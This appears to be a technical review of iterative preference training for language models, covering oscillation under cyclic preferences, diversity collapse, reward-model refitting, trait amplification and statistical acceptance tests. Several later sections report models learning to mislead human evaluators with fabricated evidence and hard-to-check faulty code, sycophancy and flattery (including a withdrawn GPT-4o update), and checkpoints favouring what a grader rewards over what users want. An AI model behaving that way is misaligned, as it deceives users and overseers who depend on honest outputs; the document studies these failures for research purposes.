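### What separates the runs that keep rising

The first iteration brought more than half of the total gain in every row of the large table except the one for merged references, so two or three iterations are enough to get most of the benefit in these settings. Later iterations can still be worthwhile if something changes, as when Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature.

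Comparing papers doesn't show much about why some runs keep improving, because their models, prompts and judges differ. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Policies kept improving when they restarted from the original checkpoint but not when they continued from an overoptimised predecessor. Iterative DPO kept improving with intact labels, but not when a tenth of them were wrong. A stalled run began improving again when its responses were more varied. In each case, the successful version either kept errors from carrying over or gave the next iteration more informative comparisons.

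These results don't establish a number of iterations that is safe in general. Suppose that each iteration had a one-in-five chance of making the policy worse, independently of the others. The chance of improving at every iteration would still be 51 per cent for a run of three iterations and 33 per cent for a run of five, but only about 1 per cent for a run of twenty. In the large table, only two of the 25 scores after the first iteration are lower than the score for the previous iteration, but the 25 include pairs of scores for the same policies.

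*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) stopped training on one of its mathematics datasets when there was no further significant improvement, so its results on that dataset don't show whether another iteration would have made the policy worse. For a larger dataset, the paper used a different set of about 160,000 prompts in each iteration to help keep the policy from drifting. New prompts may delay a plateau, so a run that uses them isn't good evidence of what happens when the prompts stay the same.

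## When do further iterations make the policy worse or send it in circles?

Published runs rarely go beyond five iterations, so they give little evidence of what happens in longer runs. In theory, a long run can fail even if every label is accurate and training solves each iteration's optimization problem exactly. The policy may keep beating its predecessor while repeatedly returning to earlier behavior, or it may end up giving a single response to each prompt. It may also settle on a mediocre response because the comparisons it generates contain no evidence of anything better.

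### Cyclic preferences

Users' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each user is consistent. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Chen and colleagues analyse what repeated rounds of IPO do in such cases. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that users prefer response $i$ to response $j$. The exact update is

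$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(P\mu_t)_i\big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

Here $(P\mu_t)_i$ is the rate at which response $i$ beats responses drawn from $\mu_t$, the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The inverse temperature $\eta$ equals $1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a large update. The reference stays fixed when $\alpha = 0$ and resets to the latest policy at each iteration when $\alpha = 1$. The comparisons all come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$ when $\lambda = 0$ and all come from the latest policy when $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ gives the exact update behind Direct Nash Optimization.

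Take rock-paper-scissors preferences with a margin of 0.3, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 80 per cent of the time each. The reference is fixed and gives each response a probability of one third, and all comparisons come from the latest policy. A policy with equal shares then stays where it is. If the policy starts slightly away from equal shares, each iteration rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by about

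$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,a^2\eta^2\lambda^2},$$

where $a$ is the margin. In this example, the factor exceeds 1 when $\eta$ is above about 5.77, and the policy then oscillates instead of settling. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy if $\eta$ is below about 3.85. Between those values the policy returns to equal shares after a small disturbance, but neither result covers a distant start. In terms of the KL weight, convergence is certain for $\beta$ above 0.26 and oscillation sets in below 0.17.

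| Iteration | Shares of A, B, C with $\eta = 3$ | Shares of A, B, C with $\eta = 10$ | Win rate over predecessor, $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.43, 0.40 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.56, 0.13 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.10 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.13, 0.02, 0.86 | 66% |
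| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.86, 0.14 | 69% |
| 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 69% |

With $\eta = 10$, every policy beats its predecessor, and by a growing margin. But each policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with one that gives equal shares, so seven wins in a row bring no progress against that fixed policy. Once the cycle is regular, the average of three successive policies has nearly equal shares. This helps explain why convergence results for such problems, including the one for Direct Nash Optimization, often concern an average of policies.

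If each iteration resets the reference, the factor is above 1 for any positive $\eta$ and $\lambda$, so the policy always oscillates unless it starts at exactly equal shares. But with $\eta = 1$, deviations grow by only 1.5 per cent per iteration and take about 47 iterations to double, so a run of five iterations would look stable.

Chen and colleagues find that DPO oscillates more readily than IPO, because $16a^2$ replaces $a^2$ in the factor. Near an even split, each extra percentage point in the win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model, so a DPO update responds four times as strongly as an IPO update to the same imbalance. For the three groups of users, whose preferences have a margin of one sixth, DPO with a fixed reference oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.38, which includes the common choice of 0.1. IPO oscillates only when $\beta$ is below about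 0.096.

Drawing some of the samples from a fixed source makes the loop more stable. If half of them come from a fixed source, the thresholds for $\eta$ double, and the run with $\eta = 10$ would settle after a small disturbance. However, the theorem that guarantees convergence is of little use for choosing settings. For arbitrary preferences among $K$ responses, with a fixed reference and samples from the latest policy, it requires $\eta < 4/(K-1)$, which means a KL weight above 0.75 for four responses and above about 250 for a thousand. All these thresholds assume exact updates and unlimited comparisons, whereas a real iteration takes a noisy, partial step.

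Chen and colleagues tried the formula on less artificial preferences using HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset that scores each response on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they chose a quality at random and used a logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a win probability. Cycles can arise because different pairs may use different qualities. This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with strongly consistent preferences, each with four responses. They applied the update 3,000 times to every case. In the cyclic cases, the average size of the oscillation grew with $\alpha$ and with the product $\eta\lambda$, though the size varied a good deal from case to case.

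These are simulations with known preference probabilities, not language-model training runs. The share of cyclic cases, about 2 per cent, depends on the random choice of qualities, so it is not an estimate of how often real preferences are cyclic.

### Rising reward and falling diversity

Consistent preferences rule out cycles, but a policy trained on them for long enough may end up giving only one response. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, in which a response's advantage over a worse one is at least as large as its advantage over any response ranked between them. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. If responses differ in quality and each iteration resets the reference, the policy converges to always giving the best response. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses. It can rise at first if the policy starts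 out giving mostly bad responses, but it eventually falls at every iteration and approaches zero.

In the earlier three-response example, four exact updates with a reset reference raised expected reward from 0.40 to 0.99 and cut the effective number of responses (the exponential of the entropy) from 2.6 to 1.1. Better training could not avoid this loss of diversity, because the updates raised the reward by moving probability to the best response.

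Whether this harms anyone depends on the users. Suppose 55 per cent of them prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy starts by giving each answer half the time. With $\eta = 10$, an IPO update multiplies the odds of A by $\exp(10 \times 0.05)$, or 1.65. With a fixed reference, the policy gives A 62 per cent of the time and stays there. If the reference is reset at each iteration, the policy gives A 99.3 per cent of the time after ten iterations, and the 45 per cent of users who prefer B almost never get it. DPO with the same KL weight and resets gives A 88 per cent of the time after one iteration and 99.8 per cent after three.

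A partly reset reference prevents complete collapse but may not preserve much diversity. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the log-odds settle at their value under the original reference plus $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ times the difference in win rates. In the 55 per cent example, the policy ends up giving A 73 per cent of the time if $\alpha = 0.5$, and 99.3 per cent if $\alpha = 0.9$.

Comparisons drawn from the latest policy aren't necessary for collapse, although Chen and colleagues also blame them. Their lower bound on the speed of collapse contains the factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is zero if all the comparisons come from the latest policy or if none do, but the update can still cause collapse in both cases. With only two answers, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.05 whatever mixture the opponents come from, so the odds of A over B grow equally fast for every $\lambda$.

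With more responses, the source of the comparisons can affect how fast the policy changes. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, and both beat a poor answer C about 99 per cent of the time. If C makes up 90 per cent of the samples, the win rates of A and B differ by only 0.013, because both are mostly compared with C. If C makes up 10 per cent, they differ by 0.090. An IPO update then changes the log-odds between A and B about seven times as much, so a policy that has stopped writing poor answers discards good ones faster too. DPO doesn't have this effect when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since its exact solution doesn't depend on where the responses came from.

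The HelpSteer simulations match the theory. In the 4,924 consistent cases, raising either $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ brought the average final entropy close to zero.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

In the results on cycles and collapse, the preference probabilities were known. In practice, a loop with a separate reward model has to estimate them, and the policy supplies the data for the next estimate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first with parameters $\theta$. The reward model responds with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise its loss $L$ on the policy's responses. If $G$ is the average learned reward minus the KL penalty, a policy that anticipated this response would maximise $F(\theta)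 = G(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, whose gradient is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \frac{\partial G}{\partial \phi}\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\,\partial \theta}.$$

PPO and similar methods use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, accounts for how a change in the policy alters the data, which shifts the fitted reward and so changes the reward the policy receives. They show that including this term is equivalent to adding a correction to each response's reward. The correction depends on how the fitted reward would change if that response became slightly more common.

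A policy that takes account of its effect on the reward model might seem likely to manipulate it, but in a simple case the opposite is true. Suppose people rate single responses, and the reward model minimises squared error and includes an adjustable constant. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to that constant is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r^*\big].$$

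The refitted reward model therefore gives the correct average reward on the policy's own responses, even if it is inaccurate in other ways. So $F$ equals the true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and optimising the policy with the refit taken into account maximises what users want, subject to that penalty. Gauthier and colleagues extend the gradient formula to pairwise comparisons, but this argument doesn't carry over, because a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between scores.

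Without the second term, the loop can settle on the wrong policy even when the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a linear reward model that learns by small gradient steps while the policy responds optimally each time. A one-dimensional version shows how this happens. Let $y$ be the amount of detail in an answer, with true reward $10\exp(-0.3(y-3)^2)$, so the ideal amount is 3. The reward model scores an answer as $wy$. The policy maximizes this score minus a penalty of $0.1y^2$ for departing from a reference of zero, so its best response is $y = 5w$.

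If the policy starts at $y = 1$ and the reward model takes one gradient step per iteration, with a learning rate of 0.005, the true reward rises from 3.0 to 9.95 over ten iterations as the answers approach the ideal. It then falls to 8.4, 6.1 and 4.9, and settles at 4.35, with $y$ at about 4.67. There, the reward model scores the policy's answer exactly right, but its slope is still positive. It therefore predicts a lower reward for less detail, when less detail would in fact more than double the true reward. The policy never gives the shorter answers that would reveal the mistake. If it accounted for the refit, it would choose $y = 2.9$ and get a true reward of 9.97.

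Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the missing correction to the reward. The exact correction requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. For direct ratings, they replace it with

$$-\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi \hat r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

which makes overrated responses less attractive and underrated ones more so, especially where training can easily change the score. This still requires the true reward. A "lookahead" version instead uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the method assumes the response is still overrated. For comparisons, the correction depends on how far the reward model overestimates the chance that one response beats another.

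They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct over 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was then trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the same Llama model scored the answers in place of human labellers, favouring text to which it assigned high probability. After training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers the policies gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

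| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the labeller's true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the labeller's true preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2 per cent is weak evidence for foresight. To compute the correction, that version gets the simulated labeller's judgement of all eight answers before choosing one, whereas standard training gets a label only for the answer it chose. The labeller also favours text typical of the initial model, so following it more closely may just keep the policy near its starting point.

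The lookahead version has no such advantage, and its estimates of whether the reward model was overconfident had the right sign 93 per cent of the time. But its lead over standard training is small. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. They compare only trained policies with each other, so the results don't show whether any policy improved on the initial model, let alone at every iteration.

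Simpler remedies also worked in a small simulation with a known true reward, where standard training stayed far from the best result. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely solved the problem. So did letting the reward model keep training on all past data, which is consistent with the gold-reward experiment, where pooling comparisons worked best. Keeping the last 500 samples instead of only the latest one didn't reliably help.

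Gauthier and colleagues' derivation requires strong convexity, but they found that it failed at all 81 points they measured. The correction that takes less compute still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with the inverse matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

### Refitting the reward to old comparisons

Another remedy changes how the reward model learns and leaves the policy's objective almost alone. As in the earlier example of answer length, a reward model that is too simple to represent the true reward needs a new fit whenever the policy's responses change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit it without collecting new responses or labels. They multiply each old pair's loss by an importance weight,

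$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_t(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)},$$

so that pairs count in proportion to how often the current policy would produce them. If the current policy is twice as likely as the initial one to write each response in a pair, that pair counts four times as much.

With unlimited data, this reweighting gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's responses. With a finite dataset, the error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so a maximum weight of 100 requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons as a maximum weight of 1 for the same bound. A pair's weight exceeds 130 if every token in its two 50-token responses becomes just 5 per cent more likely. Reweighting also can't supply information about responses that the initial policy never gave.

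In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which by itself turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. A gold reward model compared each policy's outputs with the reference responses in the dataset:

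| Task and model | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The third stage improved the score in five of the six cases. In the other case, the score fell by 0.8 points in a single run, which may be noise.

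Much of the gain over PPO seems to come from the new reference rather than the reweighted fit. In a separate single-seed test, PPO scored 59.6 per cent. Changing only the reference raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three. Moving the reference helped here but hurt already overoptimised policies in the gold-reward experiment, perhaps because the effect depends on the state of the policy when the reference moves. Ackermann and colleagues caution that correcting the reward model doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

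### Traits that build up

Further iterations can also strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. In the DPO experiments, the preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. This represents an extreme case in which users always prefer the newest model, so the labels don't depend on the quality of the responses.

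The trait reliably grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, and in some runs it reached an extreme. It mostly did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another.

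The exact solution to their DPO problem shows that restarting is less of a safeguard than this suggests. If the preferred responses come from $\pi_t$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_0$, the best fit is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{start}}$ is the model from which the cycle starts, which is also its reference. Suppose the trait's odds are already twice their initial value and $\beta$ is 0.1. One exact cycle from the initial model would raise them to 1,024 times that value, and one from the latest model to 2,048 times. Exact training would therefore amplify the trait enormously in both cases. Restarting probably worked because each cycle stopped far short of the exact solution and the next restart discarded its progress. The exception fits this explanation, since a constant learning rate and more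 data both allow more training within a cycle.

The amplified models mostly remained coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, which also scored the strength of the trait. But their writing deteriorated in ways that barely affected the coherence score. In a representative run, average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. One model, whose amplified trait was mystical bliss, answered in short sentences such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore. You're not broken."

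Amplification also differed from the entropy collapse in Chen and colleagues' theory. The models' next-word choices at first became more varied as the trait grew, and narrowed only in runs where coherence broke down.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which each cycle trains the initial model to imitate the previous cycle's outputs, seldom amplified a trait. Roe and colleagues counted a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later as amplification, and found it in 12 of 270 trials with freely generated documents. In chat-style training, the rare cases of amplification often disappeared when only the random seed changed. One case of superstitious optimism recurred in none of ten repeat runs, and one of sycophancy recurred in five of ten. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they could have missed weaker effects. Where supervised training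 did amplify a trait, the outputs usually became much less coherent. For example, one model reached nearly the maximum score for believing in luck by answering almost entirely in emojis.

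## How can one tell whether an iteration helped, and reject it if not?

Training can't guarantee that the next policy will be better, but a developer can test each new policy and keep the old one if the new one fails. This works only if the test can detect gains of the size that iterations bring. Most published comparisons are too small for that, and some have biases that a larger test wouldn't remove.

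### How much of a change is noise

The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark has 805 prompts. If a policy wins on 43 per cent of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{805}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores on separate sets of prompts, it is 2.5 points. The judge's graded verdicts and the adjustment for length change these figures somewhat. In Rashidinejad and Tian's run, the third iteration of DPO gained 0.2 points, which amounts to fewer than two prompts out of 805.

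Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces the noise, because an unusually hard prompt counts against both and only the prompts on which the verdict changes affect the difference. If a share $d$ of the verdicts on $n$ prompts changes, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With about 800 prompts, that is 1.6 points if a fifth of the verdicts change and 1.1 points if a tenth do. If a fifth change, a test would still need about 390,000 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 points.

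A judge can also compare the two policies' answers directly. This takes one label per prompt instead of two, and the old policy's score needs no measurement because a policy would win 50 per cent of comparisons against itself. Distinguishing a 52 per cent win rate from 50 per cent takes about 4,900 comparisons, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent two-sided error rate. A 55 per cent win rate takes about 780 comparisons, and a 51 per cent win rate about 19,600.

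These comparisons must be independent. A developer could get 4,900 comparisons by sampling about six pairs of answers for each of 805 prompts, but if verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, those comparisons provide only as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

A steady rise over a few iterations is also weak evidence of improvement, because three equally good checkpoints will score in rising order by chance one time in six. Noise can hide progress too. If an iteration truly gains one point and the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, the measured score will fall about 27 per cent of the time.

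These checks account only for variation in the choice of prompts and the judge's verdicts on them, but training again with the data in a different order also gives a different policy. Sun and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models three times with each method, and the 95 per cent intervals for the win rate on their test prompts ranged from ±0.1 to ±3.0 points. In a preliminary experiment, average reward and win rate on 1,024 prompts clearly rose during training, while scores on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, fluctuated too much to show a trend. A researcher who claims that a method improves the policy at every iteration must account for variation between training runs, though a developer deciding whether to keep one particular policy can ignore it.

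### Judges that reward the wrong thing

Testing on more prompts reduces noise but not bias. The simplest bias arises when the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the result. In Sun and colleagues' longest experiment, a 70-billion-parameter policy won 85.7, 88.3 and 90.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting model after one, two and three iterations. These win rates aren't evidence of what users prefer, because the comparisons were scored by the judge the policy had trained against.

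They also trained policies against a reward model fitted to that judge's preferences, as a developer with human labellers would have to. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. Even the best checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter policy beat the starting model in only 53 per cent of comparisons.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, cite a rising reward as a sign of progress. The reward model that labelled the pairs scored the responses used in three iterations at −6.57, −5.28 and −4.31 on average. But the first batch came from an existing dataset, so the first increase is not between two versions of the policy, and none of the figures measures the final policy.

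The paper's main results show how much scores depend on the judge's preference for long answers. They compare a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary iterative DPO to one trained with a version that penalises length. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
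| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first dataset only | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, three iterations | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty, three iterations | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

By raw win rate, ordinary iterative DPO produced the best policy, and it beat GPT-4. But its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and contained pointless repetition. After the adjustment for length, the policy loses to GPT-4, and on Arena-Hard it scores four points below the policy trained on one dataset. That difference could be chance, because Arena-Hard has only 500 questions.

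Length-controlled scoring fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long. It corrects only for length, so the score still reflects any other preferences the judge may have, such as for a confident tone, neat formatting or agreement with the user.

Tests with known answers do not need a judge, and their scores can fall while the judged win rate rises. With the length penalty, the adjusted win rate rose from 29.4 to 42.1 and then 50.5 per cent over the three iterations, while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 73.7 to 66.4 and then 65.8 per cent, below the starting model's 72.0.

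### Labellers who approve wrong answers

Human labellers have biases of their own, and training can exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, where they could check the answers independently. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each passage answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the passage questions, with two reward models, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) compares the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. That fall is small enough to be noise on the 250 questions in the human study.

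The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved more of the wrong answers. For the passages, the share they approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. For the programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

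Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. They didn't repeat the human study, but they repeated the training for one of the two passage settings, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the learned reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

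In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from one reward model on purpose, to imitate labellers who have no time to check a long text. The size of the effect in a well-built training run therefore remains unknown. The cause matters less for judging an iteration, because the training had failed to make the answers more accurate and a developer who looked only at approval would have called it a success.

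Other evidence points to the same gap between satisfaction and quality. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and found that later checkpoints increasingly favoured what they believed the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

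A developer can also reject an iteration after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In one example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

### Reporting the best iteration

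Researchers can introduce a further bias by reporting the iteration with the highest score. Suppose five equally good policies each have a true win rate of 43 per cent, and each is tested on its own set of 805 prompts. The highest of the five measured win rates will on average be 2.0 percentage points too high. Testing all five on the same prompts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Choosing a policy on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids the bias of using the same prompts for both. Jiang and colleagues did this in their negotiation experiments. Sun and colleagues also chose checkpoints on 1,024 validation prompts and reported results on separate test prompts. Their reported score is therefore fair, but it is for the best checkpoint saved during training. A developer who always keeps the last checkpoint may do worse.

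Changing the test prompts cannot correct for iterations that a paper leaves out. If researchers stop at the first drop in score and report only the earlier scores, no reported run will show a decline.

### An acceptance test

A developer can enforce improvement by making each new policy pass a test before it replaces the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes such a procedure for reinforcement learning in general. The user sets a baseline score and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy, favouring policies it predicts will pass. It then uses the remaining data to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's score. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The probability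 of returning a policy that scores below the baseline is at most $\delta$.

Their version tests the candidate without running it. It takes data from earlier policies and weights each episode by how much more likely the candidate would have been to produce it. For long responses from a language model, those weights become too extreme to be useful, so it is simpler to sample new responses and have people label them. With $\hat p$ as the new policy's share of wins in $n$ fresh comparisons with the old policy, the developer accepts it only if

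$$\hat p - z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} > \frac12,$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for an error probability of 5 per cent. With 3,900 comparisons, the new policy has to win about 51.3 per cent of them. A policy whose true win rate is 52 per cent passes four times in five, and one at 51 per cent passes about a third of the time. An equally good policy passes one time in twenty. One at 48 per cent passes less than once in 50,000 tests, so the policies that slip through are nearly always only slightly worse than the old one.

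This formula treats the average as normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that approximation, but it raises the pass mark to 52.0 per cent. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated task where a car must climb out of a valley. With their strictest bound, their method improved the policy using 900 episodes, while with a looser bound based on resampling the data, it needed as few as 50. In all their experiments, the share of wrongly accepted policies stayed below 0.6 per cent, although they had allowed 5 per cent. Conservative policy iteration, the older method with a proof of monotone improvement, needed more episodes to make a single change than their plot could show.

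The test's guarantee depends on the baseline. For simplicity, Thomas and colleagues keep the baseline at the initial policy's score. Every accepted policy then probably beats the initial one, but it may be worse than the policy it replaces. If the baseline is 0.50 and the current policy scores 0.62, a new policy that scores 0.58 can pass. Monotone improvement requires comparing each candidate directly with the current policy. Using the current policy's measured score as the baseline isn't quite enough, because that measurement may be too low by chance, a problem the direct comparison avoids.

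A win rate above one half still doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. To guarantee that, labellers have to rate both answers on a bounded scale, and the developer has to apply the test to the average difference in ratings.

### The price over many iterations

The error probability $\delta$ applies to each test separately, so over $k$ tests the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most $k\delta$. Ten tests at 5 per cent each allow up to a 50 per cent chance of error, while running each at 0.5 per cent keeps the total to at most 5 per cent. The 2015 paper gave the overall limit as $2\delta$ for any number of iterations, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

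The table shows how many fresh comparisons a test needs if a better policy is to pass 80 per cent of the time.

| True win rate over the old policy | 5% error per test | 0.5% error per test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 290 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,170 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 7,300 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 29,200 |

Testing ten iterations that each win 52 per cent of comparisons would take 73,000 labels at the stricter level, or 7,300 for each iteration. The gold-reward experiment with four iterations used only 1,000 labelled pairs per iteration for training. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators $1.50 to $3 for each question about a passage. At those rates, one 7,300-label test would cost about $11,000 to $22,000.

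The test has to be largest late in a run, when the gains are smallest. A test of fixed size rejects more and more policies that are slightly better, and the run stops. Stopping still satisfies monotone improvement. A developer who retrains after a rejection and tests again has to count the new attempt among the $k$ tests.

### Fresh prompts and better labels

The bound also requires that the test data played no part in producing the candidate. Suppose a developer tests twenty policies, each exactly as good as the current one, at an error probability of 5 per cent. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing one set of prompts creates another problem, because the developer learns from the failures. If the policy loses on the legal questions in the set, the developer may add legal questions to the training data, and the next score then rises more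 than the policy's general performance.

Thomas and colleagues describe a subtler way that reusing test data can bias a test. The first test decides which policy collects the next batch of data, and that batch shapes the next candidate. If the developer then tests this candidate on the first test's data again, they are checking a hypothesis that the same data helped to choose. The version of the algorithm with the guarantee discards its test data after every accepted policy. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the data, because they expect the bias to be small and a growing test set to help the algorithm accept better policies sooner. The low error rates they report come from the version that keeps the data.

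The case for reuse is weaker when people label a language model's responses. Each candidate generates new responses that need new labels, so reusing the prompts saves almost nothing.

The test measures improvement only by the standard of its labels. If labellers approve persuasive wrong answers, a larger test gives more confidence in accepting a persuasive but less accurate policy. It therefore makes sense to use better labels for testing than for training, for example from experts without a time limit or from programs that check the answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest an A/B test, which gives each new policy to a randomly chosen group of real users and counts outcomes such as purchases, though a purchase isn't always in the buyer's interest. The same conversations can then train the next policy, but some users get a worse policy while the test runs.

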